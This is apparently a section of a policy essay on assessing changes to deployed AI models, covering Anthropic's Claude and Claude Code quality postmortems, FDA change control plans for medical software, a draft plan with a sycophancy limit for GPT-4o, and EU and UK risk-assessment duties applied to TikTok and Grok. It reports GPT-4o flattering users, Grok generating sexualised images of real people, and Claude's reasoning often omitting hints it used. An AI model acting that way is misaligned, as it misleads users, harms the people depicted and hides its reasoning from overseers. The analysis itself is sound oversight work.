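The first fault was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, InfoQ (2025) reports. The routing was also "sticky", so people whose requests had gone to the wrong server tended to be sent there again. Some users were therefore affected much more than the overall percentages suggest.

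The second fault came from a wrong setting on some of the Google-designed chips that run Claude. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai or Chinese character might appear in an English answer. It affected the two Opus 4 models from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The top-k fault began at about the same time, when Anthropic deployed new code to improve how Claude selected tokens. To save time, the code used an approximate search for the highest-scoring candidates. This exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and the search sometimes returned the wrong candidates. An earlier workaround had masked the bug, but Anthropic's engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause. The fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure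 bugs behind Claude's performance issues* dates the fix for Opus 3 to 12 September. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact search, which is slightly slower.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may miss an earlier bad token. The top-k bug was also inconsistent, and the same request could fail once and then work. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware.

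Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone meant to change how Claude behaved. A duty to assess changes in a model's manner would therefore not have covered these faults. A duty to assess every change to the servers would have, but it would also cover a lot of routine maintenance. Continuously running a fixed set of questions on the live servers, as Anthropic said it would start doing, seems a better way to catch such faults.

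### Lower default effort, announced in the product

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers three changes to the software around the model. They affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | From 4 March to 7 April, or to 22 April for some subscribers | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
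| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default. Some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort, so the company made medium the default.

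This was not a silent change. A dialog in the product explained it, and Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) has a dated entry tied to a version number. That entry would satisfy even Abraham and Bucknall's stricter wording. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, added that users could opt out and that the program displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, nevertheless says the company made the change "quietly", and reports that many users complained it had not been highlighted.

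Anthropic told users about the change, but the notice had weaknesses. One programmer replied to bcherny that they had been unaware of the new default until output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day's work. The changelog called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and did not mention the slight loss of intelligence that Anthropic had measured, though the dialog may have said more. According to Nolan, Pro subscribers using the desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, could not change the setting even if they saw the notice.

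After the first complaints, Anthropic added a notice at startup, a selector for the effort level and a keyword that requested more reasoning for a single turn. Most users still stayed on medium. They may have been content with it, or they may never have thought about it. If they had preferred medium, many should have switched back once Anthropic restored the high default, whereas people who keep whatever they are given would have stayed on high. The account gives no figures for either period, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, Anthropic was in effect choosing the effort level for most of its users, including many who could have changed it with one command.

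Anthropic reversed the decision for only some users on 7 April, the date the account gives. According to the *Changelog*, the default went back to high that day for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using an API key or a cloud platform. The list omits individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) includes their return to high effort on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 among that week's changes, and Anthropic's release notes of 22 April give the exact version. Many individual subscribers therefore waited 15 days longer than the account suggests, unless they changed the setting or moved to Opus 4.7, which had a higher default from its release on 16 April.

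### A caching fault that passed every review

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can later refer to why it made an edit. It also stores a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, to make the next message cheaper and faster. If nobody uses the cache for a while, it expires and the system has to process the whole conversation again. In a comment reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Cherny explained that, in an extreme case, one message sent after an hour's break could use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance.

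On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour. A bug made the program keep deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly had no record of why it had started. The deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

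The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments, one of them run only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

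These idle sessions are routine for some users, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) counts 11 such sessions open at once and estimates that more prompting happens in them than in recently started ones. A company that tests mostly fresh conversations could therefore miss a fault that some of its heaviest users meet every day. Anthropic could have learned from usage records how common idle sessions were before it changed how they worked.

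### The length limit and tests of single prompt lines

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic prepared for its release by adding a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited the model to 25 words between actions, and to 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no loss of quality and released it with the new model on 16 April.

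While investigating complaints, Anthropic removed lines from its prompt one at a time to measure their effect, much as xAI had done with Grok's the previous July, and used a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

A drop that small is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70% of programming tasks without the line and 67% with it. If a company tried each version on a separate set of 500 tasks, chance alone would typically move the difference by about three percentage points, as much as the real effect. The company would need roughly 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the noise, but only if the line affects that kind of task. Anthropic does not say which test revealed the problem or how large the test was.

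Ablation can also miss harmful instructions. If two lines both tell a model to be brief, removing either one may change very little, so both will look harmless. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing lines one at a time can't replace comparing the whole new prompt with the whole old one.

Unlike the change in effort, the length limit seems to have been introduced silently. The *Changelog* entries for 16 April list dozens of changes, including ones as minor as terminal colours, but not the new instruction. InfoQ quotes a commenter who objected to Anthropic changing the prompt after publishing test scores obtained with an older one, and who asked the company to at least tell users when it did so. An announcement would have given users a possible cause to consider when their code got worse, but, as with GPT-4o's flattery, it could not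 have warned them of an effect the company had not yet found.

### Why the complaints were hard to interpret

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and published its explanation on 23 April. The problems were hard to detect, partly because a fault affecting a minority of sessions hardly changes the overall complaint rate. If 2% of users normally complain, and a fault doubles that rate in one session out of twenty, the overall rate rises only to 2.1%, a change that ordinary weekly variation could easily hide.

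The three changes also affected different people at different times. On 1 April, someone might have had the lower effort, the caching fault, both or neither, depending on their settings and whether they had taken a long break. A week later, Anthropic had restored high effort for some customers, but they could still have the caching fault. Together, the reports looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its tests or through its staff's use of Claude Code.

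Users trying to find the cause had even less information. A research manager at Microsoft wrote that Claude remained "extremely sloppy" with effort set to the maximum, according to Nolan. That seemed to rule out Anthropic's explanation at the time, which was about effort. The caching fault, which nobody had yet made public, might have been responsible.

Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had gone from reading widely before it edited code to editing first, and that it made more mistakes and needed more intervention from users. InfoQ considers these symptoms a close match for the three causes, but part of the decline Laurenzo measured came in late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny, writing as bcherny, pointed to two other changes from that month: Anthropic had let Opus 4.6 decide how long to reason, and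 had stopped showing the reasoning by default. Cherny thought the second change had probably distorted Laurenzo's figures. Even a thorough user could therefore mistake a change in what the program displayed for a change in the model's behaviour.

Some people also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was saving money at its users' expense. Two of the changes did reduce computing per task, although they were also meant to save users time and usage allowance. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes an industry-wide shortage of computing power at the time. Anthropic's later explanation cannot rule out a mixed motive, and a record written before each change, giving its reason and expected drawbacks, would have been more convincing.

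### Anthropic's new controls

After April, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It would continue to test individual lines by ablation, and it had built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Instructions written for one model should now reach only that model. More staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code.

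Any change that might make Claude less intelligent would go through additional tests, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which it runs under observation for a time before going further. Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain product decisions, but it did not promise to announce every change to the prompt.

This is close to what a legal duty to assess prompt changes might require, and Anthropic adopted it voluntarily after a 3% drop on a single test. That undermines the argument that assessing small prompt edits is impractical, at least for a large company with a product whose quality it can score automatically. But the new controls mainly concern intelligence, so an edit that made Claude more flattering without making its code worse could pass all of them, much as an OpenAI update that made ChatGPT more flattering passed the company's review in 2025.

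### What is known about users' thinking

Anthropic's two accounts measure how well Claude worked, but neither they nor the press coverage of them measures whether people relied on it more or less, or how carefully they checked its answers. A company could measure both by randomly assigning users different default effort levels and recording how often they accepted an edit without opening it, or how many planted errors they caught.

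Laurenzo found an increase in interventions, which suggests that people step in more when the work gets visibly worse, although the finding comes from one set of logs and Cherny disputes part of the analysis. There may be no such response when nobody is watching the work. A commenter quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation but goes unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later.

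The default that hid Claude's reasoning may have affected checking more directly. Anthropic hid the reasoning because most people did not look at it, and users could turn a summary back on. But several people who replied to Cherny said they read it so they could stop Claude when it was going wrong or notice gaps in their own instructions. The displayed reasoning is an imperfect guide, and another reply cited Anthropic research which found that when an older Claude model used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Still, these users checked Claude's work partly by reading the display, and Cherny described its removal as only an interface change. An assessment of answer quality alone would not have revealed this problem.

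Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn how far to discount a chatbot's flattery, and the same may be true of its mistakes. Someone who has used Claude Code for months presumably has a sense of which edits need a second look. If Anthropic lowers the quality without telling them, they will keep checking as often as before and miss more errors until something breaks. This is plausible, but the evidence from Claude does not test it. According to InfoQ, some users said they felt "gaslit" when Anthropic's first response implied that nothing was wrong, so the company's denials may also have led people to doubt what they had correctly noticed.

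## Change control for medical device software

Companies that sell medical software in the United States already follow rules on which changes they must assess before release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets companies make some changes without its clearance if they record them, requires clearance for others, and can approve a list of future changes in advance. Advance approval is the closest existing model for a rule on chatbots, because it lets a company keep updating its product without asking each time.

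### Which changes need a new submission

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) counts 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in December 2025, about 94% of which came through this route.

Once a device is cleared, its maker must submit a new 510(k) before releasing a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device, or a major change in its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how the agency interprets this standard. A significant effect can be an improvement or a deterioration. The standard applies even if the company calls the change a "tweak" or a "hot fix". Good test results do not remove the duty to submit, because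 the standard concerns what the change could do. To decide whether a change meets it, the maker works through four questions.

The first question is whether the change only strengthens cybersecurity. If so, the maker probably does not need a new submission, but it has to check that the change affects nothing else.

The next question is whether the change only returns the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared. If so, the manufacturer usually doesn't need to make a submission either. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have restored the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, and xAI could have restored Grok's previous prompt, without waiting for a review.

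The maker then assesses risk. A new submission is likely to be needed if the change creates or alters a hazard that could cause serious harm and that the cleared device does not already control. Serious harm here means death, permanent impairment, or an injury that needs professional treatment. A submission is also likely to be needed if the maker has to add or alter a safeguard to prevent such harm, so safety fixes are not automatically exempt, though redundant safeguards usually are. The FDA says software faults tend to be systematic, which makes their probability hard to estimate. If the maker cannot estimate it, the FDA wants the maker to judge the risk by severity alone.

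The last question is whether the change could significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job, including its speed and reliability. The maker of a diagnostic program would have to consider this question before trading a little accuracy for speed, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's default effort.

The maker must assess simultaneous changes separately and together, and compare the new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not just with the previous release. If six updates each lower a device's accuracy by one point, the maker must account for all six points at the latest update. Routine code maintenance is not automatically exempt, because it can change a device's behaviour unexpectedly, as Anthropic's faulty token-selection code did with Claude.

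If the answers indicate that no new submission is needed, the maker must still record the change, and the FDA advises it to keep the analysis behind the decision on file. If routine testing then gives unexpected results, the maker should go through the questions again. Quality rules also require the maker to review and approve design changes, show that the device meets its specification, and give the records to FDA inspectors on request. According to FDA Law Blog, a new version of those rules took effect on 2 February 2026; the FDA had described its requirements as substantially similar to the old ones. Users would learn nothing directly from records like these, but an inspector could have used them to find out whether anyone approved Grok's May 2025 instruction and, if so, who.

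### The predetermined change control plan

A company that retrains its model every few months could need a new FDA submission each time. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes listed in the plan without another submission, if it follows the agreed method. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, officials described the plan as optional.

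The FDA reissued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, describes the revision as removing references to Biden-era AI policy, so the technical advice in the December 2024 text presumably still stands. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, but they must keep to a plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then seek a seizure or an injunction.

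A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes and the performance the maker expects from each. It also states how often updates will come, whether software or people will apply them, and whether every device will get the same update. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, support for a new camera or scanner, and better performance for a particular group of patients.

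The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new data will come from, whether they represent the patients concerned, and how the maker will keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change, why, and what will prompt a new round of training.
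- Performance evaluation sets the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance, and compares the new version with both the original device and the latest one.
- Update procedures cover how the maker will install the change, tell users, watch for problems and, where applicable, return to an earlier version.

The FDA wants the protocol to state that if a change fails its performance tests, the maker will record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

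The third part is the impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the protocol limits those risks. The maker also has to consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

A plan cannot allow changes to the device's intended use, and it can seldom allow changes to the conditions or patients the device is meant for. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions. Its plan lets the maker add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but not release a version for patients, because their using the software alone would create risks that the plan does not address. In another example, retrained monitoring software can predict a patient's deterioration, when previously it could only detect it. Although this is an improvement, the maker needs a new submission before advertising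 it. Changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission too.

The labelling should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. The FDA recommends that, after an update, the labelling describe what changed, how the device now performs and the supporting evidence. Public summaries should outline the planned changes and the tests they must pass. Most of these disclosures are recommended rather than required, although the law lets the FDA require labelling and notices when a device does not work as intended under the plan. The disclosures would give users much more information than OpenAI gave them about GPT-4o in April 2025.

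### Plans in use

Predetermined change control plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised that year (16.7%) had one, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. The FDA finalised its guidance on them only that December, so the share may have risen since.

In 2024, for example, the FDA authorised Fibresolve, a program that looks for a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis in chest scans, along with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of the program's maker, describes the first update. The original version used only the scan. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the original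 when those details are missing.

The plan required the new version to be "non-inferior", meaning that the company had to rule out a fall of more than ten percentage points in either sensitivity or specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program clears. The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, whose data it had not used for training.

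| Measure | Original | Update | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals are well above −10, so the update passed. They also include zero, so the study does not show that the update is better. The margin was generous, since with this many patients the update could have scored about four points lower on sensitivity than the original and still passed. The company had also tested the original on the same 300 people. The FDA asks makers how they will avoid bias when they reuse test data, because developers who reuse a test can gradually learn what scores well on it.

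In the EU, higher-risk devices are checked by private certifiers called notified bodies rather than by a single agency, and these bodies must approve some changes that could affect safety or performance. The EU's AI Act adds rules for medical AI that continues to learn, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains. The Act lets a provider describe planned changes at the first assessment. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) compares this with the FDA's plan, since both describe versions that do not exist yet. According to the same paper, the Act's accuracy duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, so there is little experience of how the European version works.

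### A plan for GPT-4o

The draft below applies the FDA's scheme to GPT-4o as it was before the April 2025 update. All the limits and numbers in it are invented.

| Part of the plan | Draft |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Helping adults with information, writing, programming and everyday decisions. If users ask for an opinion of their own ideas or conduct, the answer should not depend on what they hope to hear. |
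| Permitted changes | Retraining and prompt edits that alter tone, length, format or the use of memory, using only the reward signals listed in the plan |
| Changes that need a new review | New reward signals; a therapy or companion role; a version for children |
| Sycophancy limit | Unjustified agreement may rise by no more than 3 percentage points above the original GPT-4o |
| Test before release | 5,000 messages that the developers have never seen, sent to both versions |
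| Rollback trigger | A rise of more than 3 points among real users on any day in the first two weeks |

The test messages would include quarrels where the user is clearly at fault, reckless plans, and factual questions that contain a mistaken belief. Graders who did not know which version produced each reply would mark whether the reply sided with the user without good reason.

Suppose the original GPT-4o does this in 20% of its replies. To pass, the new version would have to produce a 95% interval for the increase that lies wholly below three points. With 5,000 replies from each version, the interval extends about 1.6 points either side of the measured difference, so the update passes if the measured increase is below about 1.4 points. A version that was no more sycophantic than the original would pass about 96% of the time. With only 2,000 replies each, the same harmless version would fail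 about one time in three, and the company would have good reason to complain about the rule. (These figures treat the two sets of replies as independent. Sending both versions the same messages would usually make the comparison more precise.)

Each update to a model has to be compared with the original version, as with a device. If each of GPT-4o's five major updates had made it one point more sycophantic, each might have passed a comparison with the version before it, even though the model had become five points more sycophantic overall.

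OpenAI would probably use another AI model to grade so many replies. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on these plans sets no standard for validating AI graders, and cites early evidence that graders from different model families make some of the same mistakes. People would therefore need to check a sample of the grades. OpenAI would also have to keep the test messages out of training. If it used a sycophancy score as a training reward, as it later did with GPT-5, the score used to decide on a release should come from different messages and preferably a different grader.

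For the rollback trigger, OpenAI would leave a small share of users on the old version for two weeks. From each group, it would grade 5,000 conversations a day in which people had asked for an opinion of their own ideas or conduct. A true rise of five points would almost always set off the trigger on the first day, and an unchanged model would almost never set it off. If the trigger went off, the company would restore the old version without further debate.

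### Whether the plan would have stopped the release

A plan that included the sycophancy limit would probably have blocked the April version. OpenAI has not published a score for that version, so nobody outside the company can calculate the result. But users noticed the flattery within days, and an increase that obvious would very likely exceed three points on a test designed to find it. Failing the test would have been enough to block the release, because under the plan good A/B results could not have made up for it.

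It is less certain that the plan would have included the limit, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy at the time and might have left it out of a plan too. This is the best argument for having an outsider review the plan. The reviewer would only need to ask why there was no pass mark for a behaviour that OpenAI's published principles discouraged, and could do so without predicting the April failure.

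The plan might also have caught the update without any sycophancy test. The FDA asks makers to say which parts of training may change, and its examples include loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise. GPT-4o's equivalent was its mix of reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs ratings. If the plan had not listed that signal, OpenAI would have needed a new review however good the test results were. If it had, the impact assessment would have had to cover how the signal interacted with the other changes. OpenAI later suspected that this interaction caused the flattery.

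The same rules could have delayed the repair. The FDA's exemption for restoring a cleared specification would have covered OpenAI's rollback. But the stopgap edit to the system prompt was a new safeguard, and it might have needed a new submission if the flattery could cause serious harm. OpenAI had a good version to return to, so it would have lost little by delaying the edit. If the older version had been dangerous too, the rule would have delayed the only quick remedy. A plan for a chatbot should therefore approve some emergency edits in advance, such as adding a refusal or switching off a feature, and leave the full tests until afterwards.

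### Where the analogy fails

The FDA regulates a product as a device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body, and OpenAI did not sell GPT-4o for any of these purposes. Applying a change control plan to ordinary chatbots would therefore take a new law, and industry groups would resist using a broader reading of the existing one instead. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce insisted in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* that "device" should not include tools outside the legal definition.

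A specific purpose also makes a plan easier to review. Fibresolve exists to detect one disease, so a reviewer can tell which tests matter and which changes go too far. The intended use in the draft for GPT-4o covers nearly everything an adult might type, so it rules out very little. A company could turn a general assistant into something close to a companion through a series of changes in tone, each within the permitted range.

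Outcomes are also harder to measure for chatbots. Doctors had surgical tissue from 94.7% of the patients in the Fibresolve test, so they usually had strong evidence of each patient's disease. Nothing comparable can settle who was right in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues relied on the verdict of a Reddit forum, which is a collection of opinions. Factual questions in which the user states a mistaken belief do have right answers, so that part of a sycophancy test could be nearly as reliable as a medical test. The rest requires someone to decide how much a chatbot should agree with people. If a regulator set such limits for political answers, it would gain influence over what citizens hear about politics, which is a far more dangerous power than setting a minimum sensitivity for a lung scan.

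The FDA's threshold for harm also suits chatbots poorly. It mainly covers death, impairment and injuries that need treatment. The suicidal posts after Replika's change could indicate harm that serious, but most of the grief, and most of the shifts in opinion measured in experiments, would fall below the threshold. A chatbot law with the same threshold would not cover many of the effects that make silent changes controversial. If the law covered any effect on mood or opinion, nearly every update would need a submission.

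The case for assessment is stronger for chatbots than for many medical devices, because people who ask a chatbot about their marriage or their health usually have nobody to check its answers. With many medical devices, a clinician can overrule a strange result before it reaches the patient. The FDA treats removing that clinician as a major change, as the skin-lesion example shows.

For a general chatbot, a change control plan could set limits on particular behaviours that a company can measure, such as agreeing with false beliefs, and block updates that exceed them. It could not establish that the product as a whole is safe and effective. A plan would fit better where a company sells a chatbot for a stated purpose, such as therapy or companionship, because the purpose suggests what to test and which changes would go beyond it.

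### The FDA and generative AI since November 2025

The FDA has begun to face these difficulties. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that can advise the agency but cannot authorise devices, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, such as chatbots that offer therapy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) reports that the FDA had by then authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, none of which used generative AI. The plans approved so far therefore offer no direct evidence of how well such plans would work for a chatbot.

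On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and invited comments until 19 October. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the paper consists largely of 26 questions and is not guidance, even in draft. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) summarises how these systems differ from ordinary device software: people can ask them anything, they perform many tasks, and they may answer similar questions differently.

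The paper proposes judging risk on two scales, which Covington (2026) describes. One is how strongly the software directs the user towards an action, or whether it acts by itself. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Both scales would be useful for chatbots without a medical purpose, because they depend on what a function does and not on what the company calls the product. A model would rank low on both when helping someone choose a film, and high when telling someone to stop taking a medicine. The scales work less well for sycophancy, where a model can do harm by endorsing a course of action the user has already chosen.

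The paper suggests that makers could repeat a device's benchmark tests when they modify it after release. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that the paper does not specify what evidence a maker would need if an AI grader had chosen the change. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to both train and test GPT-4o raised a similar problem.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varied advice. The Chamber of Commerce supported the idea of two scales but warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

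The paper also considers letting developers of foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products, submit a file about their model to the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device's maker would still have to show that the device was safe and effective. That is hard to do if the model can change without the maker's knowledge. A therapy app that calls a model through an alias could start behaving differently overnight without any change by its maker. A fixed snapshot would reduce the risk but, as Facchini found, would not cover changes to the filters and routing around the model. The maker would need a contract requiring the model's provider to announce those changes early enough for the maker to repeat its tests.

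## Risk assessment before significant changes to online platforms

The FDA's rules on software changes apply only to products with a medical purpose, but an EU law and a British one already require operators of social networks and search engines to assess the risks of some changes before making them. Lawmakers designed both laws mainly for content that people share or search for. Regulators have since used them to investigate X over Grok, and the EU law's strictest duties will soon apply to ChatGPT.

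### The wording of the two duties

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The Article does not define what makes an impact critical.

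Part 3 of the UK's Online Safety Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, requires a further assessment before "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". The same wording appears in the Act's section on search services, *Illegal content risk assessment duties*, which is relevant to chatbots that search the web.

The British requirement applies to more changes, because "significant" is a lower threshold than "critical" and a change can qualify without adding a feature, but it covers a much narrower list of harms.

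| | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Services where users share content, and search services, large or small |
| Trigger | A functionality likely to have a critical impact | Any significant change |
| Risks to assess | Illegal content, and harm to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security | Illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, content harmful to them |

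Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explains which changes are significant in its *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026). A change counts if it is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on the risk to users. Very minor or routine changes do not count. Ofcom tells companies to consider the size of the service first, since even a fairly minor change to a large service can have a significant impact. A change is also very likely to count if it materially affects a substantial share of users, a vulnerable group such as children, or the safety measures the company adopted after its last assessment.

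Several of Ofcom's examples resemble changes to a chatbot. They include adding a new machine learning model to an existing recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees) and changing what that system is optimised for, such as viewing time or diversity of content. OpenAI made a similar change to GPT-4o in April 2025 when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards.

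Another example is a recommender system change that on-platform testing suggests may significantly affect the risk of illegal harm. The other triggers apply whether or not a company has run a test, so it can't avoid the duty to assess risk by not testing.

### TikTok Lite and the missing report

The EU's duty had its first real use in April 2024, when TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Adult users earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers, according to Lacourt (2024), in *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*.

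The European Commission, which enforces these duties, was worried that the rewards could be addictive, especially for minors. On 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its risk assessment. TikTok did not provide one, so on 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. Two days later TikTok suspended it voluntarily.

The case closed on 5 August 2024, after 105 days. In the settlement, TikTok made legally binding promises to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). TikTok could be fined if it broke them.

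The Commission could move this fast because TikTok had launched a conspicuous new feature without a risk assessment report, so nobody had to measure how addictive the rewards were. Because TikTok settled, the Commission also never had to define the threshold for a critical impact in a final decision.

### Two investigations of Grok on X

The Commission is now asking the same question about an AI system. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could tell Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used this feature to undress the people shown. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. These cases involved images, unlike the political and antisemitic replies that followed Grok's prompt changes in 2025.

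On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and limited the risks of adding Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It will also examine whether X sent a separate report on functions with a critical impact before deploying them. The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

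Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could have sent the Commission a separate report on Grok, but Grok's absence from every annual report makes that less likely. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a "related system" under Article 34, so it belonged in the assessments either way. The Commission has not yet ruled on this point, and its ruling will affect any company that adds a chatbot to a large platform.

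Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation on 12 January, partly into whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes (Ofcom, 2026). The law firm Katten interprets these changes as including both introducing Grok and later modifying it (*Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, 2026). By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. However, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok was still producing sexualised images, even when users said the people shown had not consented.

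The British case is also open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that on 14 October the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It set aside X's duties to protect children without making findings, after X had fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom promised a further update before the end of the year. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

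Ofcom is also investigating whether Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, failed in its duties to assess risks from illegal content and risks to children. It announced the investigation on 6 October (*Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026).

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March, more than three times the threshold.

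The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months, until January 2027, to comply with the extra duties. The company will then have to assess and limit systemic risks, including risks to users' mental well-being, and submit to independent audits. These duties did not apply when OpenAI released its sycophantic update in 2025 or withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026.

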